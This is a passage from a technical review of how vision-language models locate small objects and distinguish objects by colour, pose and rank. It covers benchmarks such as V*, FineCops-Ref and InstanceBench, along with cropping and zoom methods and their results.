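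2. remove the background, or encode the region again at its first-look size
3. enlarge the region from the already shrunken image, which gives it more tokens but no new detail
4. crop the region from the original photograph, which can also add detail

A fix counted only if doing the same thing to a random region of equal size did not also correct the error. When images were reduced to a seventeenth of their pixels, enlarging the relevant region of the shrunken image fixed 47 to 73 percent of the errors, depending on the model and the test. Enlarging a random region fixed 1 to 3 percent. In most of these cases, the detail had survived the shrinking but was represented by too few tokens for the model to use.

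The original pixels mattered more for text than for objects. At the same resolution, correcting 23 percent of the errors on V\* required them, compared with 50 percent on TextVQA. With a quarter of the pixels left, the shares fell to 12 and 23 percent. These figures are upper limits, because greater enlargement also corrected some of the remaining errors. Enlarging objects kept helping until they were 6 to 12 times as wide and as tall as in the model's first view, which takes 36 to 144 times as many tokens. Enlarging text beyond about four times brought no further improvement.

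The 21-pixel mug has lost more detail than any object in these tests, because its photograph keeps only one pixel in 24. Ge and colleagues found that each halving of the pixel count multiplied the odds of needing the original pixels by 1.5 to 1.6. A fresh crop from the original photograph is safer for the mug.

### Detail near the size of a patch

*Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025) tests how small a difference in shape a model can detect. Its benchmark has 2,612 questions on seven visual skills, such as counting shapes and matching rotated figures. People averaged 96 percent and the best model about 50 percent. In a separate experiment, Kanade and Ganu showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet two squares side by side and asked whether the right one was rotated relative to the left. They assumed that the model's encoder used 14-pixel patches, and chose squares from half a patch to eight patches wide.

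| Width of square | Rotated 1° | Rotated 2° | Rotated 3° | Rotated 4° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 pixels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 pixels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| 28 pixels | 0% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 56 pixels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 112 pixels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kanade and Ganu attribute the failures to patch size, but a simpler explanation fits the numbers equally well. The model may have needed a difference of about one pixel, whatever the patch size. Rotating a square of width $s$ by an angle $\theta$ moves one end of an edge by $s \sin\theta$ relative to the other. This shift is less than 0.75 pixels in every setting where the model scored zero, and 0.98 pixels or more in every setting where it succeeded at least sometimes. The model also answered correctly whenever there was no rotation, as it would if it answered "no" when in doubt.

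In a second experiment, the same model had to count between two and eight rectangles. When the rectangles were about 7 pixels long, it was wrong for every count from two to seven. At about 30 pixels or longer, it was usually right, although its accuracy fell to zero for a few combinations of size and number. These drops may be chance, because each setting probably had only about three images, judging by the scores of 0, 67 and 100 percent.

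### Small objects in indoor video

Models are better at recognising that a small object is present than at working out where it is. *PinpointQA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities with 10,094 questions about objects such as keys, phones and chargers in videos of 1,024 indoor scenes. Each model received 64 frames per video and had to say whether the object appeared, choose the nearest other object from four options, describe the object's location in words, and give it as structured data with distances.

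| Model | Present or not | Nearest object | Description | Structured location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on PinpointQA | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The decline from left to right exaggerates how much harder the later tasks are, because the tasks are scored differently. Guessing scores about 0.5 on the first task and 0.25 on the second, while scores on the other two include partial credit for correct surfaces, neighbours, relations and distances. Still, 0.37 on a four-way choice is only a little better than guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B was fairly good at detecting whether the target was there but often failed to identify the nearest object.

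PinpointQA only partly tests lost detail. Zhou and colleagues define "small" by the kind of object, so a phone counts as small even when it fills much of a frame. In long videos, 64 frames may also miss the best view, because a 270-second video gets only one frame about every four seconds.

Imperfect descriptions can still help people. Five participants searched video frames for small objects and clicked on them. Without help, their accuracy score was 62.1 percent and they took 29 seconds on average. Descriptions from the trained Qwen model raised the score to 79.4 percent and cut the average time to 15 seconds. With correct descriptions, they reached 87.8 percent in 9 seconds.

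### Cropping guided by the model's own attention

If a model attends to the right region before it can make out the detail, software can use that attention to choose a crop. ViCrop, a method by Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, does this without any training. It makes a map of relative attention, slides windows of several sizes over the map, and finds the position where each window contains the most attention. It then picks the window whose total differs most from the totals at neighbouring positions, enlarges that part of the image, and adds its tokens to those of the whole image.

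ViCrop raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 47.8 to 55.2 percent on TextVQA and from 42.4 to 62.3 percent on V\*. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to 336 by 336 pixels, which can erase the target before attention can guide a crop to it. For V\*, the researchers therefore divided each photograph into blocks of less than 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, computed an attention map for each block and joined the maps. Most of the V\* gain depended on this step; without it, accuracy reached only 47.6 percent.

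The method added about one second per question on a graphics processor. It helped less with counting and with relations between objects because it selects only one region.

### Zoom tools

A model can also choose its own crops while it reasons. In the usual arrangement, described in *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026), the model writes the coordinates of a box, a tool returns an enlarged crop of that part of the original image, and the model either answers or zooms again. Developers train this behaviour with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and, in this paper, short searches and properly formatted tool calls. On hard searches, the model soon stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, but it improved further when training encouraged it to keep exploring.

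Zooming in also lets the model specify an object's position more precisely. On Qwen3-VL's scale of 0 to 1,000, one unit in a photograph 7,680 pixels wide is 7.7 pixels. If the box for the 21-pixel mug is the right size but one unit too far to the right, its IoU is 0.46 and it fails. In a crop 600 pixels wide, one unit is only 0.6 pixels. The software then has to convert the answer back to the photograph's coordinates. If the crop starts at pixel 3,000, position 350 in the crop is pixel 3,000 + 0.35 × 600 = 3,210 in the photograph.

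Zooming to the right place doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *ViRA* (2026) compares ViRA-9B, a model trained to zoom, with Qwen3.5-9B using the same zoom tool. ViRA-9B was more accurate by 14.0 points on the original images and by 16.1 and 17.3 points on two altered versions. Without one part of its training objective, the model's last zoom covered the object at least as often, but its answers were less accurate, so that part had improved how the model read the crop rather than how it found the object.

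Each zoom also takes time. ZoomEye, a method that searches an image through a tree of smaller and smaller regions, examined 21.8 crops per image in the *ViRA* tests. *VisLens* (2026), which chooses its crops in a single pass, therefore reports response time alongside accuracy.

### Learning fine detail without zooming

Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming*, moved the zooming into training. They cropped regions that covered less than a tenth of an image and had strong teacher models write and answer questions about each crop. They kept a question only if the teachers' answers largely agreed. They then drew a box around the region in the full image and trained a smaller model to answer the question from that image. After training it on 74,000 such examples, they tested it on full images without boxes.

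This training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on ZoomBench, the researchers' own test of fine detail, from 37.9 to 58.1 percent. The trained model, ZwZ-8B, also answered about ten times as fast as models that zoom. In a smaller run with 10,000 examples, accuracy on ZoomBench was 52.9 percent with boxes drawn on the training images and 46.3 percent without them.

ZoomBench favours this method because Wei and colleagues made its questions in much the same way as the training data. Each question also comes with a crop of the relevant region. Given only the crop, the original model scored 63.1 percent and the trained model 73.4 percent, so training improved the model's answers about clearly visible details. It also narrowed the gap between the scores on the full image and the crop from 25 points to 15.

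### Scores on V\* and HR-Bench

V\* and HR-Bench are the usual tests for these repairs. *BVS* (2026) gives the average image size as about 2,246 by 1,583 pixels for V\*, 4,024 by 3,503 for HR-Bench 4K and 7,431 by 5,357 for HR-Bench 8K. V\* asks about the attributes of one object or the spatial relation between two, and HR-Bench asks about one object or several. According to *Learning Where to Look* (2026), each version of HR-Bench has 800 items because it repeats each of its 200 questions with the answer options in four different orders.

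| Model | Zooms while answering | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No | 70.2% | 67.0% | 65.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No | 85.9% | 81.9% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 86.4% | 87.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | No | 88.0% | 84.5% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 86.4% | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with zoom tool | Yes | 90.1% | 82.3% | 78.0% |
| SenseNova-MARS-8B | Yes | 92.2% | 83.1% | 78.4% |
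| ZwZ-4B | No | 92.7% | 81.8% | 79.5% |
| ZwZ-8B | No | 91.1% | 84.4% | 82.0% |
| FaithTWI | Yes | 90.1% | 79.5% | 77.3% |

The FaithTWI scores come from *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (November 2026). The others come from a February 2026 comparison by Wei and colleagues, which predates GPT-6 Astra.

V\* no longer separates the best small models well. One question is worth about half a point, so ZwZ-4B's lead over ZwZ-8B is three questions. Both models already score within the 91 to 95 percent range that Ge and colleagues got by giving older models a crop of the correct region. HR-Bench 8K has more room for improvement. Neither test requires the model to draw a box, so a high score shows that it can use small details but not that it can mark the object accurately.

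### What a crop leaves out

A tight crop can remove the objects that a relational description depends on. In the desk photograph, a crop around the small red mug shows its colour clearly but leaves out the laptop, so the crop alone can't show whether the mug is to the laptop's left. It also leaves out the other mugs, so there is little to judge "small" against. Positions change too, since an object at the left edge of a crop may be on the right side of the photograph. In Ge and colleagues' tests, zooming in on the correct region still turned between 3 and 53 right answers into wrong ones for each combination of model, test and resolution.

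Most cropping methods supply the whole image along with the crop, but the model still has to connect two views at very different scales. In *Visual Funnel*, Jung, Go and colleagues (2025) call the failure to do so "contextual blindness". In one of their examples, a model given a close crop mistakes a parking space for a traffic lane. They address the problem by adding views at intermediate scales.

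Visual Funnel first asks the model where in the image it should look to answer the question, and records how its attention is distributed. It measures how widely the attention is spread as

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \log a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the share of attention on patch $i$ and $n$ is the number of patches. $H$ is 0 if all the attention falls on one patch and 1 if it is spread evenly. If $S$ is the width of the model's input, the method takes three square crops with widths of

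$$S, \qquad (1.2 + 0.6H)\,S, \qquad (1.6 + 1.2H)\,S$$

For LLaVA-1.5, $S$ is 336 pixels, so with $H = 0.5$ the crops are 336, 504 and 739 pixels wide. The method centres each crop on the attention within the current region, resizes all three to the same input size, and adds their tokens to those of the whole image.

Jung and colleagues compared this with a single crop and with three separate crops of the regions that received the most attention. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

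| Input | DocVQA (documents) | TextVQA (text in photographs) | GQA (objects and relations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image only | 51.5% | 70.1% | 61.2% |
| With one crop | 54.2% | 76.0% | 60.8% |
| With three separate crops | 55.3% | 76.7% | 61.4% |
| With Visual Funnel | 61.1% | 79.8% | 62.2% |

The separate crops add about as many tokens as Visual Funnel does, so Visual Funnel's extra gain comes from how its views fit together. It takes about twice as long to respond as the model without crops, 890 milliseconds instead of 450.

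The benefit for relations between objects is much less certain. The large gains are on documents and text, where a wider view can include a column heading or a label. On GQA, whose questions are closer to relational descriptions, a single crop slightly lowered accuracy and Visual Funnel raised it by only one point. Distance is part of the difficulty, because Visual Funnel's widest crop for LLaVA-1.5 is 941 pixels across, too narrow for a laptop 1,200 pixels wide, let alone the laptop and the mug together. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits questions about one region and may fail when the answer depends on several regions that are far apart.

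## Fine attributes: colour, pose and state

A model can choose the wrong mug on a desk even when the image shows every mug in ample detail. The word "mug" is enough to find the only mug in an image, but if there are five, the model has to judge the colour of each, compare the results and locate the best match in the image.

This comparison requires more precision than a description does. Suppose a model's estimate of how red each mug is has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the target is redder than one other mug by $\Delta$. If the model picks whichever mug seems redder, it is right with probability

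$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $\Delta$ is twice $\sigma$, the model is right 92 percent of the time. Halving the difference lowers that to 76 percent. Keeping the difference but adding three more such mugs lowers it to 79 percent. Real models need not work this way, but the example shows why an estimate that is good enough to call a mug red may be too rough to separate two reddish mugs. Some attributes don't even have a value until the model compares objects, since a mug is "the small one" only relative to the others.

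Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *FineCops-Ref*, built a test that separates these situations. They generated descriptions from annotated photographs and graded them by what the image requires rather than by the length of the wording. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *New Dataset and Methods for Fine-Grained Compositional Referring Expression Comprehension*, later ran newer models on it:

| Model | Only object of its kind | One cue separates the target | Two or more cues needed |
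|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Grounding-DINO-L (detector) | 85.1% | 43.5% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 78.2% | 66.1% | 60.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 70.9% | 59.7% | 53.1% |

The detector, a retrained version of Grounding DINO, is the best of the three when the object's name is enough to identify it and the worst when it isn't. Attributes alone don't account for the whole drop, because the detail that distinguishes the object can also be a relation.

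### What image-text training rewards

A vision encoder trained to match images with captions has to make a photograph of mugs on a desk more similar to its own caption than to the captions of other pictures. Most of those pictures show beaches, dogs or streets, so recognising a desk and some mugs is enough. If the caption mentions a red mug, it also helps to encode that something is red. But the training data rarely includes a second photograph of the same desk in which a different mug is red, so the encoder gains little from encoding which mug has which colour.

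Hao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Referring Expression Instance Retrieval and A Strong End-to-End Baseline*, make a similar criticism of models that retrieve images from text. Their alternative compares descriptions with individual objects. For a description with vector $T$ and an object with vector $O$, the loss is

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{\,z(-t\langle T, O\rangle + b)}\right)$$

where $\langle T, O\rangle$ measures their similarity, $z$ is 1 if the description fits the object and −1 if it doesn't, and the model learns $t$ and $b$. The other mugs on the desk now count as mismatches, so the model is penalized if it gives them all the same vector.

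The resulting model beat adapted versions of older methods at finding a described object in a large collection of images. But its architecture was also different, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. It also doesn't measure how much detail ordinary caption training discards.

### Changing one attribute

FineCops-Ref tests more directly whether models check attributes. Liu and colleagues had a language model alter true descriptions by replacing a word or swapping two. "The red mug beside the blue bowl" might become "the green mug beside the blue bowl" or "the blue mug beside the red bowl". They also used an image-editing model to alter the photographs.

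For each pair of original and altered items, the tested model draws boxes on both, and each box has a confidence score. The model succeeds if its most confident box across the pair is the correct one from the original. If a model finds the object in 73 percent of the originals but its confidence is unaffected by the alteration, it should score about 37 percent. These are the results when the alteration concerns the target's own attributes:

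| Model | Finds the target in the original | Text: attribute replaced | Text: attributes swapped | Image: attribute replaced | Image: attributes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.1% | 59.6% | 50.9% | 63.9% | 62.6% |
| MM-Grounding-DINO-L | 68.3% | 55.8% | 49.4% | 54.9% | 62.6% |
| CogVLM | 69.5% | 51.2% | 46.4% | 43.5% | 53.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 66.1% | 41.8% | 43.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% |

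InternVL2.5-8B scored only 6 to 11 points above the 33 percent expected if the changes had no effect on its confidence. Qwen2-VL-7B did much better, but its score fell from 59.6 to 46.9 percent when the replaced attribute belonged to another object in the description.

Swaps were harder to detect than replacements, so Liu and colleagues conclude that models have trouble connecting attributes to the right objects. A swapped description still names only colours in the picture. In the later comparison, 12 of 13 models did worse on swapped text than on text with a replaced attribute, which supports this conclusion. But seven of the 13 did better on swapped images than on images with a replaced attribute, so the evidence is mixed.

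The confidence scores are also imperfect. For models that write coordinates as text, the researchers used the probability of the coordinate tokens, which can be high for a mug's location even when the model has low confidence that the mug is red.

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by letting models choose among candidate boxes or answer "None". Without extra training, InternVL2.5-8B chose "None" for 11.8 percent of the altered items and Qwen2-VL-7B for 5.2 percent. After training on 10,000 true and 2,500 altered items, InternVL2.5-8B chose "None" for 58.6 percent of the altered items, and its accuracy on true items rose from 73.2 to 76.7 percent. By contrast, the retraining tested on GroundingME made models worse at finding real targets. Because Yang and colleagues took their training and test items from the same dataset, the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of false description.

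Another training experiment supports the argument about what training rewards. Liu and colleagues trained a small version of MM-Grounding-DINO on true descriptions alone, and its score on replaced attributes in text rose only from 50.5 to 52.6 percent. Adding altered descriptions to the training data raised the score to 68.2 percent. Average accuracy on true descriptions was then slightly lower, at 61.7 percent compared with 63.4 percent after training on true descriptions alone.

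### Models as listeners in colour games

Colour games avoid most of the difficulties of photographs. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (Junker, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used records of games in which one person described a colour and another had to pick it out. The players saw three plain patches in one game and three grids of nine coloured squares each in the other. The rounds ranged from "far", with clearly different colours, to "close", with similar ones.

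The researchers gave nine open models the conversation and a single image of the three options, and asked whether the target was on the left, in the middle or on the right. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Listener | Patches, all rounds | Patches, far | Patches, close | Grids, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.0% | 97.0% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 87.5% | 95.1% | 80.3% | 66.5% |
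| Qwen2-VL-7B | 83.0% | 94.1% | 73.8% | 45.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 80.3% | 93.1% | 70.2% | 37.9% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 68.4% | 83.9% | 56.8% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-72B | 62.3% | 75.8% | 51.2% | 39.9% |

Qwen2-VL-72B was nearly as accurate as people on colour patches, and similar colours reduced its accuracy by about as much as theirs. Unlike the human listeners, the model could not ask the speaker questions.

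Weaker models often failed to use the context. In one round, "orange" could describe two patches, but a speaker who meant the redder one would probably have called it "red". All four LLaVA models chose the redder patch. Long or unusual descriptions weren't the main problem, because restricting the test to short conversations with basic colour words helped only slightly.

People did slightly better on the grids than on the patches, but every model did worse. One speaker described the target as "the right bottom is a bright purplish blue", meaning the lower right square of the grid on the left. All eight models whose answers the paper lists for this round chose the grid on the right. Junker and colleagues found that models tended to repeat whichever position word appeared in the conversation. The grid results therefore reflect how models handle nested positions more than how they handle colour.

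These models date from early 2025 or before, and three flat patches are much simpler than a photograph. *ColorBench* (2025) tests a wider range of colour skills, including reasoning about colour and robustness to colour changes. It notes that earlier tests examined isolated skills, such as distinguishing subtle shades.

### Pose and action

In tests that ask models to find people, posture is usually only one of many cues. *Referring to Any Person* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumanRef, which uses images containing at least four people each, with an average of 8.6. A description can fit several people, and the model should mark all of them. The 1,000 "attribute" descriptions cover posture and action, but also clothing, age, gender and profession.

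| Model | Attribute: correct share of boxes | Attribute: share of matching people found | Interaction: correct share of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around everyone | 37.2% | 100.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.3% | 49.1% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 78.0% | 52.3% | 75.7% |
| RexSeek-7B, trained on HumanRef | 86.8% | 87.2% | 84.6% |

The low share of people found doesn't necessarily reflect trouble with attributes. An attribute description fits 2.8 people on average, but most models drew too few boxes, probably because their training data usually had one target per description. The share of drawn boxes that are correct is a better measure of how well models handle attributes, although loosely fitting boxes lower it, as they do on RefBench-PRO.

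HumanRef doesn't give posture and action their own score, so it can't show whether "the person crouching" is harder to find than "the person in the red coat". In RefBench-PRO, Gao and colleagues also group an object's state with its colour, texture, material and shape. GroundingME scores state separately, and every Qwen3-VL model did worse on it than on the other discriminative subcategories. *MHPR* (2026), a later benchmark about people, focuses more on social relations and intentions, which depend less directly on what is visible.

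### Orientation that depends on something else

A model can judge some poses from the target alone, such as an upside-down mug or a person with a raised arm. To find "the mug with its handle towards the laptop", it also has to locate the laptop and compare the handle's direction with the laptop's position.

A person's own left and right are another problem, because the left arm of someone facing the camera appears on the right side of the image. *Human-Centric Image Captioning with Subject-Centered Spatial Understanding* (2026) introduces SPACE, a benchmark that checks captions of 2,981 images for 19,892 details. It scores "Action & Pose" separately from "Spatial & Orientation", which includes telling a person's left limbs from their right.

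Gaze combines both kinds of difficulty. The eyes are visible on the person, but "the woman looking at the cup" also requires the model to follow her gaze to an object. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, took 1,360 photographs of a person at a table looking at one of two to four objects. In some, the person's head and eyes pointed at the same object. In others, the person moved only their eyes, so their head pointed at the wrong object. Models including GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B then chose the object from a list of names.

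The models did much worse than people, mainly because they relied on the direction of the head rather than the appearance of the eyes. Zhang and colleagues ruled out low resolution and trouble naming the objects as explanations. They blame the training data rather than the architecture, partly because of a small experiment in which they retrained another vision model. In most photographs the head and eyes point roughly the same way, so a model can usually answer correctly using the larger, more visible cue.

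The form of the answer also matters. In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026) gave models the position of a person's head and asked for the point the person was looking at. General models were far behind specialised gaze models on this task, but came much closer on questions that need a yes or no rather than coordinates, such as whether two people were looking at each other. Training on gaze questions narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

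### Partial matches in a robot's choices

A model can also fail by acting on only part of a description. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in robot control models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a named object placed among five others of different kinds. The best model, $\pi_{0.5}$, reached the right object in 82 of 100 trials.

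In most of the 18 failures, the robot lifted something else, so poor grasping wasn't the cause. When told to pick up a yellow lemon, it went for a yellow lotion bottle. The researchers counted 15 failures involving a wrong object that shared an obvious feature with the target, such as colour, shape or possible use. They suggest that the model sometimes responds to one attribute without connecting the whole phrase to an object.

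The sample is too small to show how common this is. A 95 percent confidence interval for the share runs from about 61 to 94 percent, and all the cases come from one model on one task. A bigger weakness is that Zhao and colleagues don't report how many of the objects the robot didn't choose also shared a cue with the target. "Possible use" is a loose criterion for household objects. If four in five distractors shared at least one cue with the target, a robot choosing wrong objects at random would produce 14 or 15 such cases out of 18.

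Two other results make partial matching more plausible. When the researchers named a different object in the same scene, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached it 72 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the original target, so it responds to the wording. When they named an object that wasn't there, it still reached for something in 99 of 100 trials. It seems to pick the best available match without checking whether it is complete.

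A separate task used three objects of the same kind that differed in colour, size, shape or material. $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the right one in 81 percent of trials, almost the same as with six objects of different kinds. But a random choice is twice as likely to be right with three objects as with six, so the similar scores don't show that attributes are as easy as categories.

### Weak features, poor use of features, or expectations

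One explanation for these errors is that visual features encode an object's category but not its individual attributes. In *Learning Structured Visual Compositional Representations for Weakly Supervised Referring Expression Comprehension*, Xu, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) write that earlier work often gave this explanation. They see a deeper problem in describing each candidate object separately, and their model also has a vector for every pair of candidates. Their argument concerns specialised models trained without bounding-box labels and may not apply to general multimodal models.

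Qwen2-VL-72B nearly matched people on colour patches, so weak visual features can't be the main limit on recognising plain colours in the strongest models. Those features may still lack the necessary detail when objects in photographs are small or shaded.

Another possibility is that the features contain the attribute but the language model doesn't use it. The colour games offer some evidence for this. The LLaVA models all use the same type of vision encoder, yet the 34B version scored 80.3 percent on patches while the others scored 59 to 62 percent. The encoder's output can evidently support much better answers than most of these models gave. This isn't proof, because the LLaVA versions use different language models and training may also have changed their encoders.

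Yang and colleagues provide further evidence with a multiple-choice method, in which Grounding DINO proposed up to five boxes and the multimodal model answered with a letter instead of coordinates. On FineCops-Ref, this raised InternVL2.5-8B from 66.1 to 73.2 percent without extra training, and to 78.6 percent after training on multiple-choice examples made from the RefCOCO sets. Better boxes probably explain much of the 10-point gain on images where the detector found only one object of the target's kind. The gain was 15.5 points on images with several such objects, and the difference roughly indicates how much the format helped the model choose among them.

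Expectations about typical objects could also override what is in the image. A model might choose a yellow banana when asked for the blue one. The gaze study comes closest to showing this, since the models followed a usually reliable cue even when the eyes contradicted it, but that shortcut is specific to reading gaze and doesn't show that a banana's usual colour can override its actual colour. A direct test would show the same object in usual and unusual colours and ask for each. FineCops-Ref is poorly suited to this because it filtered out the edited images that looked least natural, probably including many with the strangest colours.

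## Repeated instances: choosing one object among many of its kind

If all five mugs on the desk are red, colour can't identify any of them. A person might instead ask for "the second mug from the left", "the mug beside the lamp" or "the mug without a handle". All three phrases could describe the same mug, but the first requires ordering the mugs, the second requires finding the lamp, and the third requires checking every mug for a handle. InstanceBench (October 2026) tests which kinds of description models can follow, and whether they choose the same location when one object is described in different ways.

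### How InstanceBench works

Li and colleagues chose photographs that contain at least four objects of the target's kind. The test has 2,918 targets in 2,000 images, and each target has two descriptions. One contains only the cues needed to identify the target, and the other identifies it in a different way, for instance by its neighbour instead of its place in a row.

The researchers tried to keep shortcuts out of the wording. If one woman in red stands among several men and colour is the intended cue, they write "the person in red", because "woman" alone would identify her. GPT-5.5 drafted the descriptions, two annotators checked each pair in turn, and people wrote about 40 percent of the final set. Two other people later tried 300 of the descriptions and chose the intended object for 95.3 and 98.3 percent of them. Ambiguous wording can therefore explain only a small share of the models'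 errors.

The test matches predicted masks to objects using the overlap score given earlier, which is more forgiving than IoU. A mask that covers a quarter of a mug and nothing else has an IoU of 0.25 but an overlap score of 0.5, so it still counts as that mug. A mask that covers two mugs of equal size scores 0.71 with both, so the test leaves it unassigned.

The main measure of selection is All-target-ID, the share of targets for which every description leads to the right object:

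$$\text{All-target-ID} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\prod_{k} A_{t,k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of targets, and $A_{t,k}$ is 1 if the mask for description $k$ belongs to target $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. A single failure makes the product zero, so a model that chooses the same wrong mug twice gets no credit for being consistent.

### Which descriptions fail

Among 22 versions of models that draw their own masks, SAMTok had the highest mean IoU, 67.1 percent. It produced a good mask (an IoU of at least 0.7) for 71.2 percent of individual descriptions, but for both descriptions of only 59.6 percent of targets. Its results also varied widely with the kind of description. The table gives mean IoU for SAMTok, the runner-up X2SAM and the weaker X-SAM, with examples adapted to the desk:

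| What identifies the target | Example | Items | SAMTok | X2SAM | X-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own features | The mug with a chipped rim | 1,273 | 78.8% | 79.2% | 72.7% |
| An end point (extremal) | The leftmost mug | 401 | 76.8% | 73.8% | 71.5% |
| A comparison | The larger of the two mugs | 113 | 69.2% | 74.1% | 61.1% |
| One reference object | The mug left of the laptop | 1,830 | 67.7% | 66.0% | 57.1% |
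| A place in a subgroup | The middle one of the three mugs on the tray | 321 | 65.5% | 60.6% | 49.4% |
| Several reference objects | The mug between the lamp and the laptop | 635 | 60.3% | 58.7% | 47.5% |
| A rank (ordinal) | The second mug from the left | 403 | 57.8% | 57.9% | 48.1% |
| Exclusion | The mug without a handle | 653 | 54.6% | 54.0% | 41.0% |
| A nested relation | The mug beside the book under the lamp | 207 | 52.1% | 47.8% | 33.3% |

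Some of these differences have causes other than the descriptions. Targets that people describe by rank may be smaller than others or stand in denser groups. To control for this, Li and colleagues paired each ordinal item with an extremal one from the same image collection. Both items had the same kind of target, and they were matched as closely as possible on target size, number of same-class objects and description length.

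Most of the gap between ordinal and extremal descriptions remained after matching. It shrank from 19.0 to 17.0 points for SAMTok and from 15.8 to 10.3 for X2SAM. The matched gaps were 25.5 points for UniPixel and 20.9 for X-SAM.

Other differences shrank after matching. SAMTok scored 15.5 points lower on nested relations than on descriptions with one reference object, but 7.3 points lower when compared with similar items that use one spatial relation. For descriptions with several reference objects, matching reduced the gap from 7.3 points to 1.6, too small to distinguish from zero. So the number of reference objects may matter less than it appears to in the table, whereas ranking objects is itself hard.

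### Why "third" is harder than "leftmost"

A model can find the leftmost mug even if it misses all the others. To find the third from the left, it must also detect the first two, count each mug once and stop at three. Suppose a model misses each mug 10 percent of the time, independently, and makes no other mistakes. It finds the leftmost mug 90 percent of the time, but the third only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time.

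*OrdinalBench* (2026) treats finding the N-th object as a procedure of this kind. The model starts at a given object and follows a rule such as "clockwise" from one object to the next until it reaches the N-th. The benchmark varies the path, from simple loops to mazes, and N, from small to very large, to test whether a model can carry out the procedure or has only learned common phrases such as "second from the left".

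The image features may already contain information about rank. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) showed two models rows of three squares and trained a simple classifier on the vision encoder's output to predict whether a square was on the left, in the middle or on the right. Even when the right-hand square of one row occupied the same spot as the left-hand square of another, the classifier distinguished them, so it must have picked up rank and not just location in the image. But three squares are much easier to order than a crowd, and a language model doesn't necessarily use everything that a classifier can extract from its input.

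Ordinals are easier in some settings. Jahin and Parvez found that on computer screens, the five best models chose the right position in a list 80 to 83 percent of the time, while guessing between the two candidates would give 50 percent. This was the easiest of their seven kinds of item. A list on a screen has a clear beginning and a fixed order, whereas people in a photograph overlap, stand at different depths and may not form an obvious row.

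### Exclusion

When a description identifies an object by what it lacks, a model has to check every candidate. To find "the mug without a handle", it has to establish that the other mugs have handles and that this one has none, not just that its handle is hidden.

For 589 targets, Li and colleagues compared a description that uses exclusion with the shortest description of the same object. Mean IoU was lower with exclusion for all eight models. The drop ranged from 9.0 to 23.1 points and was 13.0 points for SAMTok. Neither crowding nor size can explain the difference, because the image and the target were the same.

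One possible reason is that the model links "mug" and "handle" to parts of the image but gives too little weight to "without", so it favours mugs that have handles. The published breakdown of errors covers only descriptions with reference objects, so it can't show whether the wrong masks marked objects with the excluded feature.

### Wrong object or poor outline

For descriptions with reference objects, Li and colleagues sorted every mask with an IoU below 0.7 by what had gone wrong. These are the combined results for five models:

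| Description uses | Another object of the same kind | No clear match | Right object, poor mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference object | 54.2% | 19.2% | 26.6% |
| Several reference objects | 58.4% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| A nested relation | 52.7% | 22.0% | 25.3% |

The first two columns together make up the "identity errors", which account for 73 to 81 percent of failures. The middle column is ambiguous because it includes masks spread over two objects, masks on background and masks on objects that nobody had outlined in the source data. The safest conclusion is that more than half of the failures are selection errors and up to four fifths could be. Confirmed switches to another object stayed between 54 and 58 percent of all these failures when the thresholds of the overlap score changed.

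The pass mark of 0.7 is stricter than the usual 0.5, so some masks counted as failures here would pass on most tests. At 0.5, poor outlines would probably make up an even smaller share of the failures.

When both descriptions led a model to the right object, its two masks also matched closely, with an average IoU of 90 to 99 percent. Better outlines would therefore improve these models' results very little. This may not be true of other kinds of image. In Jahin and Parvez's test, most wrong answers on computer screens missed both candidates.

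### One target, two descriptions

Li and colleagues tested whether a model that finds an object from one description also finds it from other valid descriptions, as it would if its only problem were that some objects are hard to find. They used 988 targets with three descriptions each: the shortest one, a rewording that kept the same cue, and one that used a different cue. They looked at cases where a model had chosen the right object from the shortest description.

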